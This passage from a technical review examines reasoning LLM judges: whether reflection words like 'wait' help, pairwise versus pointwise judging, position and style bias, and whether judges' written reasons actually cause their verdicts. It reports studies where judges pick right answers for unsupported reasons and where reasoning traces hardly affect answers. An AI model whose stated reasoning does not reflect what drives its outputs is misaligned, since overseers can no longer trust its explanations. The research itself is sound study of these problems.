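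Voting helps more on questions with checkable answers. When RRM-32B chose among 32 candidate answers, taking five votes per comparison raised its success rate from 77.4% to 79.7%, with the largest gain, 3.2 points, on graduate-level science questions. RRM-7B's success rate rose from 66.8% to 68.2% but did not improve on the science questions.

### When solvers reconsider

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tracked the candidate answers that reasoning models reach while solving maths problems. It collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models on five sets of problems. One of the eight is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the base model of RRM-7B. A separate language model marked every line in which a solution arrived at a candidate answer, and a program checked each candidate. Human readers agreed with 94% of the marks in a sample of 100 solutions. The paper counts everything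 after the first candidate as reflection.

More than 90% of these reflections ended with the same answer as before, or with another correct one. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Since a solution usually contains several reflections, the net gain in accuracy from the first candidate answer to the final one is a better measure of their effect. This gain ranged from 1.4 to 3.5 points across the eight models, and reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens.

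Reflection helps a little. Kang and colleagues tried stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a first candidate answer. This cut token use by 30% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the hardest set, competition problems from 2025, accuracy fell by 5.8 points. Some of the loss may be due to the detector, which can stop a solution too soon.

The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. If judges do the same, simple counts will make rechecking look more useful than it is. Hong and colleagues assumed something closer to the opposite when they used Think-RM to train a chat model. They divided Think-RM's binary preferences by the length of the trace, reasoning that a long trace often means the two responses are hard to choose between.

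#### Why reflective training data still helps

If reflection rarely changes an answer, it is puzzling that training on reflective traces improves models. To investigate, Kang and colleagues took correct solutions with many candidate answers and cut them off at the first candidate, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two ordinary chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on each version. Each of the six datasets contained 28 million tokens, so the versions with more reflection covered fewer problems (3,405 in the most reflective, against 6,754 in the least).

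On average, models trained on the version of the data with the most reflection scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the version with the least. Better first answers account for 3.75 points of the gain and better reflection for 0.3, although the higher-scoring models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem. Kang and colleagues suggest that training on a trace with many reflections exposes the model to several ways of solving the same problem.

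The same researchers also tried to train models to correct their own mistakes. For about 6,000 problems, they had one solution that corrected a wrong answer along the way and another that was right throughout, and they varied the share of the first kind in the training data from 0% to 100%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored between 25.6% and 27.3%, with no trend as the share changed. The chance that it followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one stayed between 5% and 6%. Reinforcement learning on maths problems also did little to improve self-correction. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it improved first answers by 7.7 points and added 0.1 points through reflection. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

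This suggests another explanation for the Think-RM result. Training on the longest correct traces may have taught the judge to reach a better first verdict, with the visible rechecking contributing little. The same could be true of RRM, whose accuracy and reflection both rose during training. Neither project measured the accuracy of first verdicts, so either explanation is still possible.

*First Try Matters* is limited evidence against self-checking because it counts checks made before a model's first answer as part of the first try. For example, a model might write "that should be a minus sign" halfway through a calculation. Such checks might partly explain better first answers.

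### Taking away "wait"

Preventing reflection is a more direct way to find out whether it matters. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) listed 17 words that often introduce a reflection, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "verify". They reduced the model's probability of choosing any of these words to practically zero at every step of writing.

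Three models with reinforcement learning in their training did about as well as before on competition maths, with 13% to 31% fewer tokens.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |

Most of these changes are small enough to be noise. An AIME set has 30 problems, so with five attempts at each, a difference of two points is three answers. Some reflection may do harm, given the gains of four to six points on the easiest set, but overall there is no clear change.

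The ban hurt smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by distillation, much more. They lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Accuracy also fell in all eight tests of two models on questions about images, by 0.1 to 7.3 points.

The result for distilled models is more relevant here because most of the judges in this debate come from such models. RRM started from models distilled from R1, and BR-RM and F/S-RM started from small Qwen3 models. SEAL weakened reflection in RRM-7B's base model by steering its internal activations, and accuracy rose. This may be compatible with the harm from the ban, because that harm grew with the difficulty of the problems, and SEAL's maths problems were easier for its model than AIME 2025 is for most models. Steering is also gentler than the ban, since it leaves every word available.

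The ban is a poor test of reflection because it doesn't stop a model from checking its work. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and substituted its solution back into both equations. The ban also blocks ordinary words, including "but", "however", "other" and "any". A distilled model that has learned to reason with such words might do badly without them even if its reflections never corrected anything. The side effects would be worse for a judge, which needs words like "but" and "other" to compare two responses.

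#### Where the word comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced "wait" through the training histories of open models, covering 120 models and checkpoints. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the 18 the word stayed close to absent. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. (Its starting score is low partly because the prompt format didn't suit it.)

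By contrast, 13 of 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces started using the word. One of the 13 is RRM-32B's base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which uses it about three times per thousand tokens. So the rise in RRM-32B's reflection keywords added to a pattern already present in its base model.

Such a rise isn't good evidence that the words were useful. Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a model say "wait" more or less often than it already does, depending on the training recipe. OLMo-3's released training run raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens, while their own recipe, applied to the same base model, slightly lowered it. In another experiment, they taught a small model to begin sentences with "Wait" and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

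Even so, OLMo-3 clearly reacts to mistakes by writing "wait" more often. The researchers gave it partial solutions, some correct and some with one planted arithmetic error, and let it continue. Before the released training run, "wait" appeared within two sentences in 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without. After the run, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, so the model had become better at telling mistakes apart from correct steps.

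These rates can also explain why most reflection is confirmatory, even though "wait" is more likely to follow a wrong step than a correct one. If one step in ten contained an error, then out of 1,000 steps, "wait" would follow about 74 of the 100 wrong ones and about 229 of the 900 correct ones, so about three out of four uses would follow a correct step.

A small audit in the same study also suggests that an automated count of changed verdicts in judges' traces could get even the direction of a trend wrong unless people check it. Human experts labelled 60 sentences from before and after OLMo-3's training, and by their labels the share of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another's were close to the experts'.

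### From solvers to judges

The solver results are the best available evidence on what reflection does, but judging differs from solving in ways that could make reflection either more or less useful.

Because a judge chooses between two verdicts, reversing a wrong one always corrects it, whereas a solver that gives up a wrong answer often finds another wrong one. Corrections should therefore be easier for a judge, but because the alternative is always available, it is also easy to abandon a right verdict. If a judge with 80% accuracy reversed one verdict in ten at random, it would correct 2% of all verdicts and make 8% wrong, lowering its accuracy by 6 points. To improve accuracy, rechecking has to pick out the wrong verdicts, and having only two options doesn't make that easier.

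Comparing its own answer with the responses may help a judge decide when to recheck its work. Suppose a judge works out a maths problem and gets 12, and the responses give 14 and 15. Either the judge's answer is wrong or both responses are, so it has a good reason to check again. If one response gives 12 and the other 15, the judge has some independent support for 12 and can stop. A model solving the problem alone has no other answers to compare with its own. On maths and code, a judge could therefore be better than the models in *First Try Matters* at rechecking when it has made a mistake, and the net gain could be larger than 1.4 to 3.5 points. However, if the judge's wrong answer also appears in one of the responses, the judge will treat the match as confirmation, and models with similar training often make the same mistakes.

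In ordinary conversation, a judge has no result of its own to compare with the responses. Rereading two pieces of advice may bring up a new consideration that favours the one it initially rejected, and then another that favours its original choice. Unless the people who labelled the pair also cared about the new consideration, a reversal is close to random, and random reversals lower the accuracy of any judge whose first verdict was better than chance.

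## Whether seeing both responses together helps

The benefit of comparison could come from what a judge writes or simply from the pairwise format, since a judge can read both responses and still grade them separately. RRM used more comparison keywords after training, but the format stayed the same, so the increase doesn't show whether the format helps.

### Why a relative choice might be easier

A pointwise judge has to score each response on a scale and apply that scale consistently. Suppose it is one point stricter in some traces than in others. If it scores two responses in separate traces, the extra strictness may lower only one score and reverse their order. If it scores both in the same trace, the extra strictness lowers both scores equally and cancels out. A pairwise judge can also see how the responses differ, such as the one changed word in the cat example.

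*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measures how reliably judges rank AI systems and estimates the ceiling on that reliability, however many test questions are used. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ceiling was 0.62 with a generic pointwise scoring prompt, 0.80 with the pointwise prompt written for MT-Bench, and at least 0.95 with pairwise judging. The poor result for pointwise scoring was therefore partly due to the prompt. Pairwise judging introduced a new error, because judges favour one position. If researchers show each pair in only one order, this bias is 1.23 times as large as the median difference they are trying to detect.

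### Flips, ties and the scoring rule

A pairwise judge may change its verdict when the responses swap places, and a pointwise judge may give both the same score. Neither result shows a clear preference, so how researchers count these cases can determine which format appears more accurate.

In an invented example, two judges evaluate the same 100 pairs of responses. The pairwise judge picks the better response in both presentation orders on 70 pairs and the worse one in both orders on 12, and on 18 its choice changes with the order. The pointwise judge scores the better response higher on 72 pairs, lower on 13, and ties the two on 15.

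| Judge | Undecided pairs earn half credit | Undecided pairs count as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| Pointwise | 79.5% | 72.0% |

Giving half credit for a flip is the same as averaging accuracy over the two orders. The two judges score within two points of each other if flips and ties both get half credit or both count as errors. But a researcher who averages the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders and counts pointwise ties as errors will report 79% for the pairwise judge and 72% for the pointwise judge. One who requires the pairwise judge to be right in both orders and gives half credit for pointwise ties will report 70% and 79.5%.

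If a developer shows each pair in only one order, a flip goes unnoticed and position decides the verdict. A tie is at least visible, and in reinforcement learning it gives both responses the same reward, so it doesn't push the model towards either.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares pairwise and pointwise judges that reason, trained from the same Llama models on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs. In 17,000 pairs, which used prompts from real chats, the worse response answered a deliberately altered version of the prompt. In the other 5,000, which used maths problems, the worse response was a solution with a wrong answer. The pairwise judge saw both responses together and earned a reward for naming the better one. The pointwise judge scored each response in a separate trace, from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, and earned a reward if the better response got the higher score.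 Its training therefore relied on comparing responses, although it never saw two at once.

The table gives percent accuracy on JudgeBench and on the part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) with checkable answers. For pairwise judges, the half-credit figure is the average accuracy over the two response orders. For pointwise judges, it is the share of pairs judged correctly plus half the share of ties.

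| Judges and test | Pairwise, half credit | Pointwise, half credit | Pairwise, both orders right | Pointwise, ties as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPE | 58.3 | 58.5 | 43.9 | 53.8 |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 58.5 | 61.7 | 45.4 | 57.7 |
| 70B, PPE | 72.6 | 71.9 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| 70B, JudgeBench | 70.8 | 68.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judges do better on the stricter measure, where the gap is about 10 to 12 points for the smaller judges. With half credit for undecided pairs, the pointwise format leads by 0.2 and 3.2 points at the smaller size and trails by 0.7 and 2.5 points at the larger one. JudgeBench is small, so gaps of two or three points on it could easily be due to chance. The pointwise judges' advantage comes mainly from leaving fewer pairs undecided, rather than from being better at telling good responses from bad ones.

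The smaller pairwise judge in the table was also trained to be consistent, with a reward given only when it was right in both orders. This raised its both-orders accuracy on PPE to 43.9%, from 39.1% for a version that saw both orders but received a separate reward for each. Accuracy in single orders hardly changed, so the judge became more consistent but no better at finding the right response.

Averaging removes many of the ties. Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 sampled scores per response for the pointwise judges and took a vote over 32 verdicts for the pairwise ones. On checkable answers, the pairwise judge then led by 61.9% to 60.7% at the smaller size and trailed by 73.7% to 74.8% at the larger. On Chatbot Arena users' votes, it led by 60.6% to 60.1% at the smaller size and by 67.0% to 65.1% at the larger. The larger pointwise judge had scored only 50.6% on those votes with a single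 score per response, so repeated scoring removed most of its apparent weakness. The pairwise judges kept a small advantage on human preferences, some of which may be due to remaining ties.

Another of their judges saw both responses but gave each a score instead of naming a winner. It reached 59.7% on PPE's checkable answers, compared with 59.2% for the ordinary pairwise judge. On RewardBench the two were 0.1 points apart. Any benefit of the pairwise format evidently doesn't depend on naming a winner.

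None of these experiments controlled what the judges wrote. The pairwise judge was told to compare the responses in detail, while the pointwise judge was told to describe an ideal answer and compare the response with it. Pointwise traces were also shorter, at 300 to 400 tokens against about 500, which Whitehouse and colleagues attribute to the lack of a comparison between responses. The pointwise judge did nearly as well without that comparison, so an imagined ideal answer may be a reasonable substitute for a second response. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reported, on a conference poster for *J1*, that a judge trained on both formats outperformed judges trained on only one.

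### Choosing among a model's own solutions

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for the pairwise format in *V1*. In their experiments, a model writes several solutions to a coding or maths problem and has to pick the best one without running the code or seeing the answer. It rates each solution from 1 to 10, either on its own (pointwise) or side by side with another (pairwise).

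Comparing every pair among 16 solutions would take 120 calls to the model, so V1 runs a tournament with 16 to 48. Each solution first meets a minimum number of opponents. After that, the tournament pairs solutions with similar records, because those comparisons are the most informative. The final score of solution i is its win rate, weighted by the margin of each result:

μ_i = Σ_j w_ij v_ij / Σ_j w_ij, where w_ij = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, τ)

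r_i and r_j are the two ratings, v_ij is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and τ is a small minimum weight. As long as τ is below 1/9, a 9–3 win counts six times as much as a 6–5 win.

On 165 competition programming problems, the pairwise method picked a correct solution 73.3% of the time and the pointwise method 66.1% of the time for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of gpt-oss-120b. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the figures were 46.1% and 39.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also chose among eight of its own patches for each of 300 real software issues. It resolved 33.3% of the issues with the pairwise method, 28.3% with the pointwise method, and 26.3% by always taking the first patch.

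Singh and colleagues trace many of the pointwise failures to saturation, in which the model gives nearly everything a top score. On one problem, 4 of 16 solutions were correct, yet 12 received 10 out of 10. The pointwise method picked a solution that was too slow for large inputs, while the pairwise method picked a faster, correct one. On another problem, the only correct solution got 8 and a wrong one got 10, so comparing the solutions helped where better tie-breaking wouldn't have.

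The tournament also had the advantage of combining several calls into each final score, whereas each pointwise rating came from a single call. Singh and colleagues matched the total number of calls at 64 and still found a large gap for the Qwen3 model on coding, with about 45% for pairwise judging and 33% for pointwise. But they apparently used the extra pointwise calls to write 32 solutions and rate each once, instead of rating 16 solutions three times and averaging the ratings. Averaging helped J1's pointwise judges, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of the pairwise format.

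Singh and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve coding problems and judge its own solutions, once with pairwise judging and once with pointwise judging. The pairwise version scored 6.5 to 7.3 points higher on three sets of problems when each model chose among 16 solutions. Some of that lead came from writing better solutions, since on the set with the largest gap, the pairwise version's solutions were about six points more likely to be correct before any selection.

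The reward may have hurt the pointwise model too. The model was rewarded only for rating correct solutions close to the top of the scale and incorrect ones close to the bottom, which encourages the clustering at the extremes that causes ties. A tournament can still separate two solutions that both have top ratings if they have different results against other opponents. J1's reward depended only on which response got the higher score, so it did not encourage its pointwise judge to push scores to the ends of the scale. This difference may explain why the pointwise format did so much better in J1.

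Small judges may need the second response more. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) reports that small judges guessed almost at random when they rated reasoning traces one at a time but stayed stable when they compared them. The paper used accuracy for the first task and ranking measures for the second, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

### When the difference is a distraction

A side-by-side view also draws attention to differences that shouldn't matter. If two answers are equally correct but one sounds more confident, confidence may be the only difference left to judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes pairwise judges easier to mislead.

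After a judge had evaluated two MT-Bench responses, a language model, o3-mini, rewrote the less preferred one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judge evaluated the pair again. Averaged over four judges and the three kinds of rewriting, about 35% of pairwise preferences switched to the rewritten response, compared with 9% of preferences based on absolute scores. The largest judges, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, were about as easy to sway as those with 3 billion.

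In a second experiment, both responses in each pair followed the same formatting instructions, which a program could check, but only one had the distracting feature. Judges were told to consider only the formatting, so the right answer was a tie. Absolute scores tied on 85% to 93% of pairs. Pairwise judges could also declare a tie but did so on only 2% to 7%.

The second experiment is more convincing because it has a correct answer. In the first, a switch isn't necessarily a mistake, since o3-mini may have improved the response while rewriting it. Nor does a low rate of switching necessarily mean that a judge is good, because a useless judge that gave every response a 7 would never switch. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured changes in preference on MT-Bench, not accuracy.

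Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had already found in *The Comparative Trap* that the better format depends on the test. Across several GPT models, pairwise judging was more accurate on MT-Bench, the ordinary test, while pointwise judging was more accurate on the adversarial part of LLMBar, the difficult one. In each adversarial pair, one response follows the instruction and the other looks more polished but doesn't follow it.

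They also looked at the explanations pairwise judges gave for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64, the judge correctly described a weakness in the response it chose but gave that weakness too little weight when comparing the two responses.

The proposed remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each response without seeing the other, then read both responses and both analyses before choosing. In a control version, the judge sees both responses but is told to analyse them one at a time. This comes close to separating the effect of seeing both responses together from the effect of comparing them in writing. The table averages the published accuracies for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

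| Method | LLMBar, adversarial | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 75.2 | 55.1 |
| Pairwise, no explanation | 66.9 | 66.3 |
| Pairwise, free explanation | 63.7 | 65.3 |
| Pairwise, separate analyses with both in view | 67.7 | 65.4 |
| Pairwise, analyses written in isolation (PREPAIR) | 74.8 | 65.1 |

On LLMBar, analyzing each response separately beat a free explanation by four points even when both responses were visible, and hiding the other response added another seven. On MT-Bench, all four pairwise methods scored within about a point of one another, so written comparison made no noticeable difference.

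The reversal between the two tests is harder to interpret because Jeong and colleagues used different pointwise scoring methods. On LLMBar, they weighted each pointwise score by its probability, which Wang, Zhang and Choi later found breaks most ties. On MT-Bench, they used the whole-number score, which produces many ties. People could also declare ties on MT-Bench, but there is no reason to expect a judge's ties to fall on the same pairs. The pointwise format may therefore have been at a disadvantage on MT-Bench, the test it lost.

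The effect also shrank in stronger models. PREPAIR raised accuracy on LLMBar by 18 points for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4o-mini, 3 for GPT-4 and 0.3 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, pointwise judging beat ordinary pairwise judging by less than two points, or 6 of the 319 pairs. These results come from 2024 chat models and give little reason to expect that seeing both responses together would greatly mislead today's best judges.

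### What later studies found

Studies since then have found problems with both formats. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) compared scores and pairwise verdicts from the same judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and found that they conflicted on 23% of pairs. That figure includes pairs with tied scores where the pairwise verdict named a winner, which is probably common on a scale from 1 to 5. Pairwise verdicts also contradicted one another. In about 15% of the small sets of responses, the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, or called A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. Most of these contradictions involved ties. Using the probabilities behind the scores and verdicts cut conflicts between the two formats to 15% and contradictions among pairwise verdicts to 4%.

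*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini often gave unstable pairwise verdicts on questions where their own scores for the two responses were almost equal. The average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Forcing a judge to choose can therefore make a negligible difference look like a clear preference. If the responses are equally good, neither choice is an error, but a language model trained on those choices will still learn from noise.

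*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found that neither scoring replies one at a time (pointwise) nor comparing two together (pairwise) was significantly better overall. Many models gave every reply the same pointwise score, so all their pairs were ties. When scores did vary, pointwise scoring could be much better. On coherence, for example, Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with the labels was 0.35 with pointwise scores and 0.25 with pairwise verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

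The evidence that pairwise judging amplifies distraction comes from judges that hadn't learned to reason at length. Jeong and colleagues tested short explanations, and Tripathi and colleagues read verdicts and scores from token probabilities, apparently without letting the judge write an analysis first. Reasoning at length might make a judge harder to distract. Thinking made Qwen3-4B much less sensitive to the order of the responses, and RM-R1, a pairwise judge, resisted misleading style well on RM-Bench.

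But reasoning doesn't remove position bias. J1's 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge changed its verdict on about 21% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. None of these studies repeated the distractor test on the same model with thinking on and off, which would show directly whether reasoning makes a pairwise judge less vulnerable to distractors.

### Training on the right differences

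If seeing both responses draws a judge's attention to irrelevant differences, training might teach it which differences matter. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a pairwise judge whose reasoning trace has four fixed stages. The judge first lists the differences between the responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, checks both responses against every criterion, and weighs the results to reach a verdict. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.

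A large Qwen model wrote the example traces. When it drafted the criteria, it saw the prompt and the list of differences but not the responses, so that it couldn't choose criteria to justify a response it already favoured. The differences and criteria from traces with correct verdicts served as reference evidence for reinforcement learning.

In that second stage, another model matches the judge's claims to the reference evidence. Each claim can match only one item, and only as many claims count as there are reference items, so the judge can't raise its score by listing extra claims. The alignment score is the sum of the match scores divided by the number of reference items, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The reward is this score if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, with four reference items and matches of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, a correct verdict earns 0.5. Two correct verdicts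 can now earn different rewards, so the judge can learn even from a pair on which all its verdicts are right.

The ablations compare this with training on the verdict alone, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter judge. Spurious correctness is the rate of correct verdicts that lack support from the reference evidence. All figures are percentages.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness |
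|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Then rewards for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Then rewards for verdict and differences | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict nearly doubled spurious correctness and lowered accuracy on RM-Bench, where style is often misleading. On a separate set of pairs with human preferences, the same training raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%, but the judge found 54% of the reference reasons, down from 68%. So a judge that compares both responses in writing can become more accurate while its stated reasons get worse.

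These results are the best evidence so far that the content of a written comparison matters, because the format is the same in every row. They aren't conclusive, because the judge in the last row also received from its teacher a list of the differences that should have decided each pair. The list might have improved its verdicts even if it had never written the differences down. Measuring spurious correctness also depends on the reference evidence being complete. A correct verdict based on a good reason that isn't on the list would look spurious, and the last judge was trained specifically to match such lists. The experiment didn't include a pointwise judge, so it doesn't show whether a judge needs to see both responses.

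Training on pairs can also help a judge that will see only one response at a time. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether a response meets a single criterion, such as being free of hallucination. For each training response, a language model wrote a second one to the same prompt that was as similar as possible but had the opposite label. A different model checked each pair in both orders. They then trained the judge both to label single responses and to pick the response in a pair that met the criterion. The judge wrote a rationale before each verdict and was tested on single responses.

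The judge trained on both single responses and pairs averaged 90.4 across six criteria on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. A judge trained only on single responses scored 87.9, and one trained only on pairs scored 75.9, compared with 74.5 for the untrained model. Training on pairs helped noticeably only when combined with training on single responses, the task the judge would later perform. The combined training also included new responses that the judge trained only on single responses never saw, so some of the 2.5-point gain could come from the extra data. Deciding whether a response meets one criterion is also a narrower task than judging which of two responses people would prefer.

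Even so, the result fits with J1, whose pointwise judge learned from a reward based on pairs of responses and did about as well as the pairwise judge on most measures. In both cases, contrasts between responses during training taught the judge something it could use when scoring a single response. A pairwise judge's advantage over an ordinary pointwise one may therefore come partly from training, and giving the pointwise judge the same contrasts in training could remove some of that advantage.

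## Whether the written reasoning produces the verdict

The *RIGHTDIFF* experiments showed that a judge can become more accurate while its stated reasons get worse, so the verdict may not depend on those reasons at all. If a judge has in effect chosen response B before it starts writing, the rechecking and comparing in its trace can't improve that choice.

This kind of dependence is called mediation. The prompt and responses can affect the verdict directly, because the judge can still read them when it names a winner, or indirectly, through the trace it writes about them. The trace mediates their effect on the verdict to the extent that their influence passes through the text. If a judge gives B a 93% chance of winning before it writes anything and 95% afterwards, the trace contributed very little. If the chance rises from 50% to 95%, the trace decided the verdict, though the extra computation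 might have done so whatever the words were.

Researchers can test whether the written reasoning produces the verdict by cutting the reasoning short, by altering its content to see whether the verdict changes accordingly, by giving it to another model, or by predicting the verdict from the judge's internal activations before it writes any text. A simpler test is to check whether judges give the same reasons as people, but this doesn't show what caused the verdict.

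### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The Qwen team at Alibaba ran this simpler test in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, published in February 2026. The team started with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose between two responses and explained why. They used GPT-5 to split the explanations into single, concrete claims and to drop duplicates and general praise. They sampled 250 examples from each of four domains and kept the examples with three to seven claims.

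Each judge had to list its five most important reasons before its verdict. Another model compared the list with the points people had made, scoring each match from 0 to 1. A reason could match only one point, so a vague reason couldn't count several times. Rationale consistency is the total match score divided by the number of points people made, averaged over all examples. If people made four points and the judge matched two fully and one halfway, it would score 2.5/4, or 62.5%.

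In one example, a user asked for ads of up to 100 characters for "Tips", telling people to play their game in advance. The expert preferred response B because A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, but also noted that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 gave three of the expert's four points, including the broken limit, while o3-mini gave none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and the heading in which B claimed to be under 100 characters, without checking whether either response kept to the limit.

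This example suggests why the two models are about equally accurate overall while o3-mini's rationale consistency is almost 50% lower. A judge can often reach the right verdict by relying on a surface feature that tends to accompany quality, but it is much less likely to match several specific reasons by luck. The best of the 19 models in the study scored only about 40% on rationale consistency.

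That figure makes judges look somewhat worse than they are. A judge that lists five reasons can match at most five of an expert's seven points, and it gets no credit for a good reason the expert didn't mention. The ranking of the models is more reliable. A different matching model gave nearly identical scores, and the order was similar on creative-writing pairs labelled by other people. But o3 and o3-mini do most of their reasoning in a trace that OpenAI hides. The study scored the list they wrote afterwards, which may leave out what decided the verdict.

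#### Rewarding the reasons as well

The team then trained two Qwen3 models as judges on HelpSteer3. The team rewarded one version of each model only for the right verdict. For the other version, it multiplied that reward by the average precision of the listed reasons, which is higher when more of them match human points and when the matches come early in the list. Suppose people made four points and the judge gives the right verdict with four reasons. If its first and third reasons match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If its third and fourth match, the reward is (1/3 + 2/4)/4 = 0.21. The reward is zero if the verdict is wrong or no reasons match.

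| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Training on the verdict alone lowered rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 25.1% to 21.1%, while rewarding both the verdict and rationale consistency raised it to 37.2%. On creative writing, which the training didn't include, verdict-only training lowered consistency from 23.9% to 16.8%, and the combined reward raised it only to 25.3%. The judges seem to have learned mainly what HelpSteer3's experts look for.

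A chat model trained with the 30-billion-parameter combined-reward judge also scored higher on creative writing than one trained with its verdict-only counterpart (69.1% versus 62.0%). On hard prompts, the 2.1-point gap was within the margin of error.

In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 labelled flaws in the listed reasons, including praise for one response with no comparison to the other. Training on verdicts alone raised the share of reasons with this flaw from 17.8% to 62.0%, and the combined reward cut it to 0.05%. RRM's keyword counts had suggested that training on verdicts makes judges compare slightly more. Those counts covered a different judge and its whole trace, so both results could be correct, but rewarding verdicts doesn't guarantee more comparison.

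During training, the two versions got the verdict right about equally often, even as their reasons diverged. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted them, so a judge can learn to give good reasons without learning to base its verdicts on them.

The higher benchmark scores don't prove that better reasons produced better verdicts. As with *RIGHTDIFF*, the reference reasons may have taught the judge to notice certain faults whether or not it writes them down. A judge could also choose a response for its length and then list the same points a person would have made. Its reasons could match human reasons in either case, so showing that they cause the verdict requires an experiment that alters the written reasoning.

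### Cutting the trace short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, stopped models at each point in their traces and measured how likely they then were to give their eventual answer. They define the causal importance of reasoning as

CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, p_k is the probability of the eventual answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. CIR is close to zero if the model favours its eventual answer from the start.

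Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. The causal importance of the reasoning trace, meaning how much the answer depended on it, fell on 19 kinds and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also trained a version to answer without a trace. It did about 5 points better on average on puzzles where the original traces ended up both unimportant and uninformative to another model. On the remaining puzzles, the version with a trace did 18 points better.

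This control makes it much more plausible that the low scores reflect traces that don't affect the answer. If judges follow the same pattern, RRM's traces should affect its verdicts most in maths and code, where it clearly beat DirectJudge, and least in chat and safety, where on average it did not.

But a trace can be useful even when its causal importance is low. Suppose a judge is undecided for the first tenth of its trace, then becomes 95% sure of its verdict and stays there. Using natural logarithms, the divergence between 50% and 95% is 0.142, so the judge's CIR is only about a tenth of that, 0.014, even though its confidence rose from 50% to 95% during the trace. Long traces with a lot of confirmatory reflection will tend to score low for this reason. A judge that starts undecided between two verdicts can score above 0.216 only if it leans towards the other verdict at some point before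 settling. The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.15 that Yu and colleagues used, mostly on puzzles with many possible answers, therefore may not suit pairwise judging. The probability at the start of the trace would be more informative than the average.

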